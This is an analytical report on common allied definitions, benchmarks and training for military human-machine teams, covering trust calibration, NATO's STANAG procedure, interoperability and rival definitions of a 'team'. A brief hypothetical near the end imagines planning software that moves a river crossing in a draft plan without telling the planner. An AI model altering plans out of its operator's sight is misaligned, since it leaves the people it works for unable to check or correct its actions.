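# Common Definitions, Benchmarks and Training for Military Human-Machine Teams

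## Human-machine teams and military standards: the background

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that depend on each other to do a shared task. Armed forces apply the phrase to many arrangements, from a staff officer working with planning software to a pilot flying alongside drones, and official definitions differ on how much initiative the machine must have for the arrangement to count as a team. The human member, or operator, is the person who uses, supervises or works beside the AI system, whatever their rank or trade. Countries that fight as allies now bring such teams with them, and they increasingly use the same software. Allies have long agreed military standards so that their forces can work together. It is an open question how far this method, used for shells and radio frequencies, can be applied to people working with AI.

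The machine in a human-machine team can be software that only gives advice. For example, a planner in a brigade headquarters who has to get several thousand soldiers across a river can give decision-support software the maps, the available units and the commander's aim. The software returns several courses of action, which are plan options that set out who does what, when and with which support. The planner corrects some, discards others and takes the rest to the commander.

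*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the US Army's interest in supply convoys where soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than the convoys then in use. The soldiers still have to know what the trucks behind them will do at an obstacle, so the designers have to build in a way for them to find out.

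The same study describes Skyborg, a US Air Force programme for cheap autonomous drones that fly with a crewed fighter. An ordinary fighter carries its sensors, weapons and pilot in one airframe. With drones alongside, the air force can send sensors ahead of the pilot and accept the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, but the pilot has to direct the drones while flying.

The planner may have an hour to check the machine's work, and the pilot a few seconds. But any of these teams can fail even when each member performs well alone. For example, the drone may turn exactly as its designers intended when the pilot expected it to go straight. Preventing such failures takes teamwork skills, such as communication, coordination and mutual checking. These are distinct from skill at the task itself, so even a very good pilot may lack them.

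### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Konaev and colleagues define trust in this setting as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. Trust calibration means matching trust in a machine to how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Without it, an operator can lose time by leaving a capable machine unused, or act on the mistakes of a limited one.

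The last few words of that definition matter most. Suppose a route-planning program produces a usable route 95% of the time on well-mapped roads, but only 60% of the time after a flood has washed out bridges. An operator who accepts every route will do well in dry weather but send 40% of convoys on unusable routes after the flood. An operator who learned to ignore the program during the flood will reject good routes for the rest of the year. No single level of trust suits both conditions, so the operator has to know which one applies. Konaev and colleagues cite a real case of uneven performance. After an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its software had recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation but performed poorly when people behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking beside a bicycle.

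Trust is an attitude that researchers infer from questionnaires, behaviour or brain activity. Reliance is whether an operator follows, checks or sets aside a machine's advice, and this is what affects the outcome of an operation. Operators can trust a machine without relying on it, and vice versa. One planner might say in a survey that she trusts the software but still redo its arithmetic, while another might distrust it but accept its plan because there is no time to write a different one.

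Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the operator has other evidence that it is wrong, such as a second sensor reading or a radio report. It is narrower than trusting a machine too much, which can also happen when the operator has no contrary evidence.

Engineers can help with this by making machines more reliable and better at explaining themselves. Konaev and colleagues found that American defence research had mostly focused on such improvements, and that few programmes studied trust in human-machine teams directly. They considered the engineering necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on a person's age, personality, culture and past experience. They suggested that commanders from some allied countries might be slower to trust AI than others, and that this could undermine coordination within a coalition. The worry is reasonable, but the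 evidence for it is thin. It comes largely from a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents and 25 percent of American ones said they trusted AI. That comparison is between civilians, and China is not part of the alliance. An earlier study of attitudes to robots, by contrast, had found Americans the most positive.

### How NATO agrees a standard

NATO, the alliance of 32 European and North American countries, takes its definition of a standard from the international standards bodies. A standard is a document, reached by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) gives examples ranging from ammunition sizes and rail gauges to the vocabulary troops use. The allies' armies had fought the Second World War with incompatible weapons and ammunition, so the allies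 set up a standardisation agency in 1951, two years after NATO was founded.

In a NATO standardisation agreement, or STANAG, member countries commit to implementing a common standard so that their forces can work together. The STANAG is a covering document, and a separate publication contains the technical or procedural content. NATO also issues non-binding standardisation recommendations, but only for equipment and supplies, and for matters that do not affect whether forces can operate together.

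The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) divides the procedure into seven phases, from identifying a need to reviewing the standard in use. Any interested party can propose a standard, and heads of government can order one. If a standard is proposed rather than ordered, NATO staff ask the member countries whether they see the need and have the capacity to do the work. A senior committee then writes a task that names a working group, a target date and the conditions under which NATO will issue the result. The working group must first look for an existing civil or national standard to adopt. It writes a new one only if it can find nothing to adopt or modify and no outside standards body to develop one with.

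The draft then goes to each country for ratification. National officials work out what equipment, courses and software the standard would require, and choose one of six responses. The country can ratify the standard and implement it now or later, in either case with or without reservations, or it can decline to ratify or decline to take part. If the responses satisfy the committee's conditions and nobody objects, the Standardization Office asks permission to issue the standard under a silence procedure, in which the standard passes unless a country objects within ten working days.

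At that point no army has changed anything, and each country still has to carry out the actions listed in the STANAG's implementation section. For a standard on procedure or training, that can mean rewriting national doctrine, changing courses and trying out the new rule in exercises. For equipment, it can mean adding the standard to technical specifications and purchasing programmes. Countries report their own progress through an electronic tool, and the committees monitor the reports and encourage countries that are behind. A country that finds it cannot do what it agreed to amends its response.

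### Why agreement does not guarantee implementation

Under the same directive, allies must implement standards in accordance with their ratification responses. A country that entered a reservation about half of a standard therefore only has to implement the other half, and a country that ratified for future implementation does not have to implement any of it yet.

In October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, told Sabine Siebold of Reuters that 14 member countries had reserved the right to deviate from the alliance's standard for 155 mm artillery shells. He said this had left 14 different types of shell. He blamed the shrinking of the defence market after the Cold War, which he said had led each government to protect its own manufacturers.

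Ukraine's gunners faced the consequences in combat. Osman Tasman, a former NATO adviser on land armaments, describes in *The NATO ammunition interchangeability challenge in the land domain* (European Security & Defence, 2026) how several countries sent guns, shells, fuzes and charges that became mixed in Ukraine's supply chain. Gunners sent photographs of the parts to allied headquarters and asked which they could safely fire from which gun, but often nobody knew. NATO staff counted more than 60,000 theoretical combinations among the products of five countries, far too many to test.

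Reservations were one of several problems. Some ammunition standards cover whether a round fits the gun but not how it flies. Manufacturers' guarantees may permit only certain brands of shell, and national law may require a country to repeat tests an ally has already done. Above all, Tasman writes, each member remains sovereign over how and when it implements a standard it has ratified.

Governments know this. In an action plan that defence ministers endorsed in February 2025, NATO (2025) invited members to enforce its munitions standards in their contracts with industry. Seventeen months later, NATO (2026) was still promising, in a strategy that leaders endorsed at the Ankara summit, to update, develop and implement standards faster. Allies have been trying to make shells interchangeable since the 1950s, and software that changes every few months is unlikely to be easier to standardise than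 an old, physical and fairly stable object.

### The three dimensions of interoperability

The purpose of standards is interoperability, the ability of allied forces to act together effectively. NATO's *Interoperability* (2023) explains that allies do not all need the same equipment, provided that their different systems can connect and exchange what they need to. NATO divides interoperability into technical, procedural and human dimensions, and *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each of them.

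Technical interoperability concerns systems and equipment. For example, if French forward observers, the soldiers who locate targets for the guns, send a position in a format that a Spanish battery cannot use, the shells miss or land on friendly troops. This dimension gets most of the attention. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is Interoperability* (2025), more than 2,700 specialists spend three weeks each year in Bydgoszcz, Poland, testing whether over 600 national digital systems work together. In November 2026 the trade publication Shephard reported in *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* that the alliance was looking to AI to connect national command systems, possibly faster than its standards committees could. If this works, it may bypass some of the standards, but it will only move data between systems, without changing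 the people or their rules.

Procedural interoperability concerns doctrine and methods of work. Two allied officers can use the same software and see the same screen, yet disagree about who has the authority to approve a strike. The strike may then go ahead without proper authority, or someone may block it without the right to do so.

Human interoperability depends on language, mutual understanding and trust. Deni and colleagues cite troops who know too little English or French to pass on critical information. They also raise the subtler issue of whether and how a subordinate can raise concerns about an order. This issue directly affects human-machine teams, because a junior operator who suspects that the software's plan is wrong may have to tell a foreign colonel, which is easier in some armies than in others.

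The dimensions overlap. NATO puts terminology under the human dimension, while Deni and colleagues put it under the procedural one. Allies do not always need the highest degree of interoperability. NATO's scale runs from 0, for forces that cannot operate together, to 3, for fully integrated forces. Level 1, at which forces stay out of each other's way, may be enough for disaster relief. The alliance has no agreed method for measuring its forces' level. Outside developers have mostly built tools for the technical dimension because the others are harder to measure. Deni and colleagues conclude that implementing standards is often necessary for interoperability but not always sufficient.

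### Words, thresholds and training

A proposal to standardise human-machine teams could mean any of three things, and they differ in cost and in what they would achieve.

Allies could standardise their terms, and NATO already keeps a terminology database, NATOTerm, with more than 10,000 definitions. If one country calls any planning software a teammate and another reserves the term for machines that act on their own initiative, their reports on team performance describe different things. A shared definition would remove that confusion, but it would not make any team better.

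Performance thresholds rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed task, measure and pass mark against which testers judge a system, a person or a team. NATO has such a threshold for small-arms ammunition. According to European Security & Defence, a country sends a new cartridge design to a NATO test centre in Britain or the United States, or to a certified national one. If the design passes every test in a common manual, NATO declares it interchangeable, and samples from later production are tested to confirm that the factory still makes the same thing. Large artillery has no equivalent, partly because of cost, but also because open-air firings are hard to repeat exactly and the allies struggle to agree on a reference weapon. Human-machine teams look more like large artillery, because operators differ, software changes and results depend on the situation. Testers would also need a baseline to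 compare the team with, such as the result of the person or the machine working alone. Without one, they might rate a team highly for getting 80 percent of its decisions right when the machine alone gets 85 percent.

Training standards would set out what operators must learn, or what they must be able to do when they finish. A STANAG could include such standards, since it can call on countries to change their national courses and to use the standard in exercises. NATO's non-binding recommendations could not, because they cover only materiel. The wording of the requirement would matter a great deal. If every operator must complete twenty hours of instruction, a country can comply by keeping an attendance list. Requiring every operator to be able to catch a machine's faulty recommendation would call for a test with a task, a measure and a pass mark, which again raises the difficulties of setting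 a threshold.

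## The proposal for common allied standards, and the objections to it

Several researchers and officials have each proposed part of a common allied standard for human-machine teams. Together, their proposals would have allies agree on what AI systems must do and what operators must be able to do with them. The proposals cover the systems in much more detail than the operators.

### Who has asked for what

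In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that allies need formal agreements on developing and using military AI, including the kinds of operation in which each is willing to use it. He also wanted common formats for the data that AI systems use, which allies could write into NATO standardisation agreements. He suggested wargames in which commanders could practise with AI before a crisis.

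In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Stanley-Lockman (2021) focused mainly on testing. She proposed that the United States and its allies use existing agreements to test AI systems together, and that they document the data and models behind those systems. She also suggested that NATO's standardisation office work on how robust a system must be for a given operation, a question with no civilian equivalent. For example, developers might have to record the lighting in their training images, or state whether a decision-support program is acceptable in a city or only in open country.

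At the same centre, Konaev and colleagues asked American and allied researchers to study whether cultural differences in trust hamper multinational operations. They also wanted research on how reliable a machine must be at minimum, and whether that minimum varies with the operator.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) wrote *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* on behalf of two policy institutes, Britain's RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, and addressed it to the American and British defence ministries. They recommended systems compatible with those of allies, early engagement in NATO standardisation agreements, and metrics defined clearly enough for every part of an organisation to judge performance in the same way. They intended those metrics for ministries tracking their own progress, not for a test that all allies would take. They also adopted an American list of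 seven workforce roles, from AI expert to end user, but did not set out what an end user should be able to demonstrate.

The most senior of these proponents is Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy. In May 2026 he told a conference in Denver that allies need agreed standards for how they train and document AI models, how they attribute the products, and how much confidence is enough to act on. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* quotes him at length, but he does not ask there for standards on training people. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a policy institute, has proposed a common baseline for NATO and the European Union that it calls "responsibility by design".

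Most of these proposals come with a deadline. Lynch said the next three years would decide the matter, and GLOBSEC US Foundation gives it two or three. Wasser and Wallin (2025), in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone*, urged allies to lay the foundations before a war starts. These dates are hard to take literally, since Lin-Greenberg was already calling for early cooperation in 2020. But delay does make common standards harder to adopt, because each country is meanwhile buying systems and writing courses that it will later be reluctant to change.

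### Two reports in front of one commander

Lynch illustrated the problem with a hypothetical case. Two NATO members each train an AI model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities. Each sends a report to the same NATO commander, and the reports contradict each other. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence.

Suppose that Country A reports an armoured column in a rail yard and Country B reports none. This can happen even if neither country's model is broken. A may count recovery vehicles as armour while B labels them as engineering equipment. B may have trained its model on summer images, and the yard may be under snow. Or A may have set its model to miss as little as possible, while B set its to limit false alarms.

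Some invented figures show what documentation would be worth here. Say that A's model detects 95 percent of columns but also raises an alarm at 30 percent of empty yards, while B's detects only 60 percent and raises false alarms at 5 percent. Take 1,000 yards with a column and 1,000 without:

- Where there is a column, A reports it 950 times. B misses 40 percent of those, so the two reports conflict in this way 380 times.
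- Where there is no column, A wrongly reports one 300 times. B correctly reports nothing in 95 percent of those cases, which gives 285 conflicts.

A commander who sees this conflict should therefore put the chance of a column at 380 in 665, or 57 percent. That may justify sending a drone to look, but not a strike. The estimate assumes that half of all yards hold a column and that the models err independently, so it would change if snow confused both models.

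Suppose that A's analysts check every alarm against a second source before they send a report. With these checks, A reports 90 percent of columns and raises false alarms at 6 percent of empty yards. The same calculation gives 360 conflicts with a column present and 57 without, so the chance of a column rises to 86 percent. A's model and its documentation have not changed, so the commander can reach the right figure only by knowing how A's analysts work.

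Lynch's standards would help with much of this. Documentation would give the error rates of the two models, attribution would show whose model produced which report, and an agreed threshold would settle whether 57 percent is enough. But none of these standards would cover the analysts' checks, which changed the answer by 29 percentage points.

### From certified machines to certified teams

The case for standards that cover people as well as systems generalises from this example and starts from the fact that allies share both AI products and the crews that work with AI. In November 2018, for example, Australia hosted an exercise for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Stanley-Lockman, engineers there tested control software that had components from four of the five countries and was meant to let a single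 operator direct 17 different uncrewed systems. NATO's Maven Smart System now gives staff from many member countries the same AI software.

Different people act differently on the same output. Konaev and colleagues warn that trust built into a system for one team may not carry over to new human members. They cite a US Army laboratory study of soldiers in self-driving vehicles, which found that four groups, sorted by personality, background and initial attitudes, responded differently to the same automation. They also describe a flight-simulator experiment in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after an automated fire warning, although the other engine readings were normal. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice when the automation failed, so an ally cannot assume that a long-serving crew will monitor it carefully.

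These studies show that individuals differ, but they do not compare one ally's operators with another's. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 21 percent of Canadians said they trusted AI, against 34 percent of Spaniards and 43 percent of Turks. This is better evidence than the comparison with China that Konaev and colleagues used, since all three countries are in NATO. But it too covers only civilians, and a Turkish officer who has trained on a system for a year may trust AI much more or less than the Turkish public does. If most of the variation is between individuals, allies would gain more from testing each operator than from harmonising their national courses.

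If both steps hold, a commander cannot predict what an ally's team will do from a certificate for the machine alone. This conclusion seems right, but it does not by itself show that allies need common training. They could instead test the team's finished product, such as the reports that A's analysts send, and let each country decide how to get its people to that level. Common training becomes necessary when crews are mixed, because an operator from one country may have to take over from another mid-task, and the two need to expect the same things of the machine and of each other.

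### AI changes faster than allies agree

A NATO standard has to pass through a working group and 32 national governments, and the software may be several versions newer by the time they approve it. Stanley-Lockman also notes that testers can validate a machine-learning system only for the conditions in which they test it, and that a system which keeps learning in service may develop behaviour its certificate does not cover. Allies could be left with a certificate for a product that nobody uses any more, or with operators who learned to catch the old model's mistakes but miss the new one's. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the charity Dignitas Ukraine, drew a similar lesson from the war. In The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, she says of military standards and procedures that "everything has to be adjusted and has to be adjustable all the time".

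Supporters can reply that a standard can specify the task and the measure of performance, such as how often a team sends a convoy down an unusable road, without describing the technology. It can also require a new test after each major update. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, favours machine-readable standards so that companies can test against them repeatedly under operational conditions. Some human skills also change more slowly than software. For example, an operator will need to check a recommendation against an independent source whichever model produced it.

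Common allied standards work well for definitions and procedures. They are less convincing for pass marks, because a test of whether people catch a machine's errors has to contain realistic errors, and those change with each generation of models, so somebody would have to keep rewriting the test. Stanley-Lockman's answer is to keep testing a system throughout its life, which avoids outdated certificates but costs more than a single examination.

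### Law, policy and the use of force

Differences over the use of force are harder to deal with because they are often deliberate. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. A German government that restricts such weapons is making a political choice, and its allies should not override it through a technical committee. A common test could do this by accident if testers marked operators down for hesitating before a strike, because that would treat one country's rules as the right answer.

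The 23 NATO members that also belong to the European Union are subject to another set of rules. GLOBSEC US Foundation describes NATO's main aim in defence AI as interoperability, and the EU's as sovereignty, industrial capacity and control over critical technologies. It sees the main danger as "unmanaged decoupling", in which the two develop separate systems and rules without deciding to. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), finds no unified international framework for military AI, and contrasts the EU's approach with American support for flexible standards that favour innovation.

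The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, so national governments largely set their own policies, and EDR Magazine's *The role of ethical and responsible AI in European defence and security* warns that their ethical standards may fragment. However, defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory", according to one person quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. EU funding can also carry conditions, and the law firm CMS says the European Defence Fund will not pay for a weapon that selects and attacks individual people without meaningful human control. A European manufacturer may therefore build in an approval step that an American competitor would leave out, and operators of the two systems would have to learn different jobs.

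NATO and the EU share some language. GMF's *From Divergence to Cooperation* notes that an EU white paper on military AI refers to NATO's principles of responsible use, which include lawfulness, reliability and traceability. The American government's plan, by contrast, calls for "secure and reliable" systems without defining either word. Agreement on principles makes a common vocabulary easier to reach, but a principle of reliability does not specify how reliable a system must be.

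Allies could also keep their current rules and disclose them. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, proposes that each country declare its threshold for lethal action in machine-readable form before it joins a shared autonomous system. For example, Country A might let an air-defence system fire at a missile unless a person intervenes, while Country B requires a person to approve every shot. If both have declared their rules, the software can apply each country's rule to its own launchers.

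Allies would still have to settle politically whose rules apply when B's radar finds the missile and A's launcher fires, and who is accountable afterwards. If the stricter rule always applies, everyone must move at the pace of the most cautious ally, which may be too slow to stop the missile. If the launcher's owner decides, B may contribute to an action that its own policy forbids. A training standard could, however, make sure that a Canadian officer at a German console knows whose rules apply. Examiners could also leave the decision to fire out of the common test and examine only whether the operator noticed that the machine had mistaken a lorry for a missile launcher.

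### Sharing secret test data

Stanley-Lockman expects allies to hesitate before sharing test data, because a useful test shows where a system fails, and that information would be very valuable to an enemy. Results about people carry the same risk, since a record of which crews accept false alarms would help an enemy deceive them. Allies also have reason to fear that a partner will misuse what they share. Lin-Greenberg recalls that Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. Even governments willing to share face obstacles. Lynch counts 32 national classification systems in the alliance, and under most American defence contracts the contractor holds the rights to the data.

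In *Securing the Black Box*, Vasile argues that opaque algorithms undermine the trust that coalitions need between states. A country that keeps its results secret asks its allies to rely on a system they cannot inspect.

Allies have agreed to share very sensitive material before. Britain and the United States agreed in 1946 to exchange intercepted communications, and their agreement included a technical appendix on equipment and procedures. Stanley-Lockman lists American testing agreements with 11 countries that let the partners use each other's facilities for a fee and exchange data legally. She suggests that countries decide in advance which parts of their testing they are willing to share.

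Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, offers a partial way around the problem. It lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three allies want to know how many errors their teams made in total. Each country splits its own count into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. A country with 12 errors might use 40, −35 and 7. Each country then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but no country has seen another's count.

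Lin-Greenberg suggests the method for tasks such as identifying targets from pooled satellite images. It is less suited to certification, because a commander needs to know how a particular ally's team performs, which a total does not show. More elaborate versions could reveal only whether each team passed. Federated learning lets countries train a shared model without sending their data to a central store, but Stanley-Lockman cites an estimate that it needs ten times as much computing as training on centralised data.

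Tests of people may be easier to share than tests of machines, because examiners can invent a scenario and plant faults in a training version of the software without revealing real weaknesses. Such tests are less realistic, however, and an operator who catches planted faults may still miss real ones.

### Whose standard would it be?

A country that already has a working system is well placed to write the test, and will naturally write one that its own system passes. A training standard can also favor one company. If the required skills follow the menus of that company's product, every country that adopts the standard will train its soldiers to use that product. Lin-Greenberg expects states that are good at AI to play a dominant role in an alliance's norms, standards and doctrine. GLOBSEC US Foundation lists Europe's dependence on American cloud services, computing and software among policymakers'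 main strategic concerns. Kaushal and colleagues' advice to engage early in NATO agreements is sensible for Britain and the United States, but early engagement is also how a large ally can get a standard that suits its own interests.

The largest ally has the same advantages without a common standard, which weakens this objection. Without an agreed standard, the most widely used product becomes the standard by default, and no other government has a say. NATO's procedure at least lets each member comment, enter reservations or object. Small allies can also have influence. Lin-Greenberg points to Estonia, whose expertise in cyber warfare gave it a leading role in NATO's doctrine on the subject.

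Estonia had experts to send, however, whereas many members have few people who understand both AI and military operations. Stanley-Lockman observes that governments may be reluctant to post such people abroad because they need them at home. The best protection is probably to word requirements so that they can apply to any supplier's system. For example, a standard could require that an operator can detect a faulty route and report it to the commander, rather than that the operator can use a particular alert panel.

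### Could common software replace written standards?

If software can translate between national systems, allies may not need to make those systems alike. Criscuolo has said that AI could do this in the long term, which would let NATO spend less on specific standards and more on what he calls "mediation services". Allies can also all buy the same platform. Their operators would then see the same screen and could take the same course from the supplier, and the allies would not need to negotiate a standard that half the members might ratify with reservations.

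This may well be right for data formats, and it would save years of committee work. Translation does not solve the commander's problem in the rail yard, however. Software could put the reports of A and B into the same format and even convert A's vehicle categories into B's. It could not show whether A's analysts had checked the alarm unless A had recorded this, which A would do only if somebody had asked. The translation can also be wrong, so allies would need some way to test it.

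Operators can still differ in how they use a shared platform. The pilots who shut down the engine all had the same warning. Common software makes common tests cheaper, since examiners have only one system to prepare and can compare operators from different countries directly. It is therefore better seen as an opportunity to introduce a human standard than as a substitute for one.

### Options short of a full standard

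Allies can get some of the benefit without a full standard that binds each country to the same tests and courses. The easiest step is to agree on a shared vocabulary. For example, they might agree that "85 percent confidence" means reports with this label were correct in 85 of every 100 test cases, and that a report must state whether a person checked it. Lynch's requests for common descriptions of data and common documentation of models are largely of this kind.

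Under mutual recognition, each country tests its own systems and accepts other countries' certificates if they meet agreed conditions. Stanley-Lockman's proposal to offer testing as a paid service would help countries that cannot afford their own facilities. It also has a technical benefit, because predictable performance on an ally's unfamiliar test range is better evidence of a system's robustness than results from home tests alone. As of 2021, the American agreements left a large gap in Asia because they did not include Japan, South Korea or India. Governments could in principle recognise operators' certificates in the same way, but they would first have to agree what the operators had been tested on.

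Allies would share a minimum standard of training, to which each country could add its own law, doctrine and equipment. Stanley-Lockman mentions a possible model, Britain's simulator training for air-to-air refuelling, which analysts have suggested offering as a service to European countries with similar aircraft. Some of the instructors may come from the crews of air-defence ships. Kaushal and colleagues note that these crews have long experience of setting limits for an automated system, comparing its data with a commander's judgement and deciding how much freedom to give it. None of these proposals includes evidence on whether a short common course would make operators better at catching errors.

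Allies can also limit who takes part and what they work on. Stanley-Lockman notes that smaller groups often cooperate outside NATO because consensus among all members is harder to reach, and she considers the Five Eyes a suitable place to put NATO's standards into practice. Konaev and Chahal (2021), in *The Path of Least Resistance*, propose logistics and maintenance as a field for allied work on AI. In 2019 the United States and Singapore chose disaster relief for their joint work. Mistakes in disaster relief can still kill people, but the partners can start comparing how their operators work with a machine without first agreeing on when it may kill.

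## How American, British and NATO documents define the team and its operators

British, American and NATO researchers and officials do not yet mean the same thing by a human-machine team, although a shared vocabulary would be the easiest part of a common standard to agree on. Some count any soldier using AI software as part of such a team, while others require the machine to have a job of its own. They all want operators to be trained, but British and American policy does not specify how good a trained operator has to be.

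### What counts as a team

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note often cited as JCN 1/18, guides how the British armed forces develop up to 2035. It describes human-machine teams as people, AI and robots that a force has integrated into its warfighting systems so that it can use the strengths of each to beat an opponent. This is more a description than a definition, since the glossary has entries for automated and autonomous systems but none for the team. Software counts as well as robots, because the ministry expected AI to become more common and important in command and control and in cyber operations.

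The ministry uses an example from chess to show why integration matters. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to any mix of people and machines, against opponents who included grandmasters and players with more powerful computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the win to the amateurs' better process for working with their machines. One tournament is weak evidence about headquarters work, and chess programs have improved enormously since, but the example explains why the ministry treats the way people and machines work together as an advantage in itself.

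*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, uses a definition from earlier research. It defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. To count as a team member, the machine must be capable of interdependence and have some autonomy in how it carries out its work. A soldier's gun, helmet and map therefore do not count, however much the soldier relies on them. Several people are also not a team if each reports separately to a superior and gets separate orders back.

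The committee uses "autonomy" to mean independence in a particular function, which is different from intelligence. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy in protecting itself, while a person who may act only when ordered has very little.

O'Neill and colleagues (2020) use a similar definition in their research review, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. In their definition, an autonomous agent directs some of its own behaviour, has its own role or set of tasks, and works interdependently with people towards a shared objective. They included only empirical studies that met this definition, and found 76. Their findings may therefore not apply to a soldier who occasionally asks a chatbot a question.

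A NATO research group, HFM-247, worked on the same subject. A NASA presentation to the group, also called *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, emphasizes communication. NASA's researchers wanted automation to communicate with operators in a more human, goal-directed way and to show the reasoning behind its recommendations, so that operators could judge how much to trust it. This was NASA's model, and the allies have not adopted it as a definition. The National Academies list three principles from NASA's work: people and machines should exchange information about goals and reasons, the machine should show what it is doing and why, and the operator should be able to change who does which task.

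The broadest definition comes from Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute. Their definition has four parts: a human, a machine, the interactions between them, and the interface through which these happen. The machine needs only a degree of agency, meaning that it makes some determinations itself in support of a mission. Nurkin and Siegel complained that people usually picture humans working with anywhere from one to several hundred or more uncrewed vehicles, although the overwhelming majority of interactions with AI involve algorithms with no physical form. They urged the Pentagon to expand its definitions to include decision-support software.

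### One planner and a chatbot

None of these authors worked through the case of a planner who uses a chatbot, but their definitions give different answers to it. Suppose that the planner who has to get a brigade across a river now has planning software built on a large language model, and can use it in three ways:

- **Looking up a fact.** She asks how much weight a bridge can carry, and the software answers.
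- **Drafting.** She asks for three courses of action, criticises them, and has the software revise them until one is good enough to take to the commander.
- **Monitoring.** The software reads incoming reports overnight, finds one about damage to the bridge, moves the crossing to another site in the draft plan, and alerts her.

| Whose definition | Looking up a fact | Drafting | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
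| UK Ministry of Defence | A team, if the software is part of the headquarters' systems | A team, on the same condition | A team, on the same condition |
| National Academies | Not a team | A team if each depends on the other's work | A team |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Not a team | A team if the software has tasks of its own | A team |
| NASA's model for HFM-247 | Hardly a teammate | More of a teammate if it explains its reasons | More of a teammate if it explains the change |
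| Nurkin and Siegel | Probably a team | A team | A team |

Drafting is the hardest case to classify. If the planner could have written the options herself and only borrows some wording, she is using the software much as she would use a map. But if she relies on it to set all the timings and rework them whenever she changes the plan, and it relies on her for the commander's aim, the two depend on each other. The same product can therefore be a tool for one planner and part of a team for another, so allies could not use a list of approved products to define what counts as a team.

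NASA's model distinguishes initiative from teamwork. In the monitoring case, software that moved the crossing without telling anyone would show initiative but not teamwork, because the planner could wake up to a plan she did not recognise.

The British description covers all three uses, but the ministry limited its 2018 note to narrow AI, which developers build for specific tasks, and warned that its conclusions would no longer be valid if machines approached general intelligence. Modern chatbots fit this limit poorly because language models are much less specialised than the systems the ministry had in mind. *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026) lists drafting orders, summarising reports, writing code and comparing alternatives among their uses. It also describes AI agents that pursue an objective through a series of steps, check their own progress, and divide staff work among themselves.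 The UK Ministry of Defence still lists the 2018 note on its website, but it has continued to develop its thinking. For example, *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024) is a preparatory paper for a newer concept note on how people and machines make decisions together.

The choice of definition would matter as soon as a standard based a requirement on it. In a hypothetical headquarters, 40 people use software only to look up facts, ten use it to draft plans, and two supervise its monitoring. If allies agreed to train every member of a human-machine team, the broadest definition would cover all 52 people, while the strictest might cover only two.

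A definition can also be too broad to use. The British ministry notes that Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which AI replaced human decisions. This unintentionally restricted the sale of ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, and the state quickly repealed the law. A military definition that covered every use of software would also be too broad, because it would include tools such as spellcheckers.

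For training, the broader definition is still the better starting point. A planner who looks up a bridge's weight limit and gets the wrong figure can send a tank over a bridge that won't hold it, even if the planner was never part of a team by the National Academies' definition. The narrower definition is more useful for research and for testing teamwork, because people and machines have little to coordinate unless each has a part in the task. Allies could use both definitions if they gave them different names.

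### The dispute over "teammate"

Some researchers object to treating AI as a member of a team. The National Academies quote the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who asks whether designers can deliver a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances" because they make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people stay in control.

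His worry applies to the planner. If a human colleague tells her that the east bank is clear, she can usually assume that he has read a report, knows that lives depend on it, and will have to answer for a mistake. A language model can produce the same sentence when there is no such report, and nobody can hold it to account. If she trusts it as she would a colleague, she may skip a check that she would have made on a tool. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on military AI, warns that believable but incorrect output from such models may mislead operators into poor decisions.

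Some research strengthens Shneiderman's objection. Wynne and Lyons, whom the National Academies cite, study how far people see a machine as a teammate, which for them includes seeing it as altruistic, benevolent and emotive. Planning software can be useful without these qualities, and an operator who believed that it meant well might check it less carefully.

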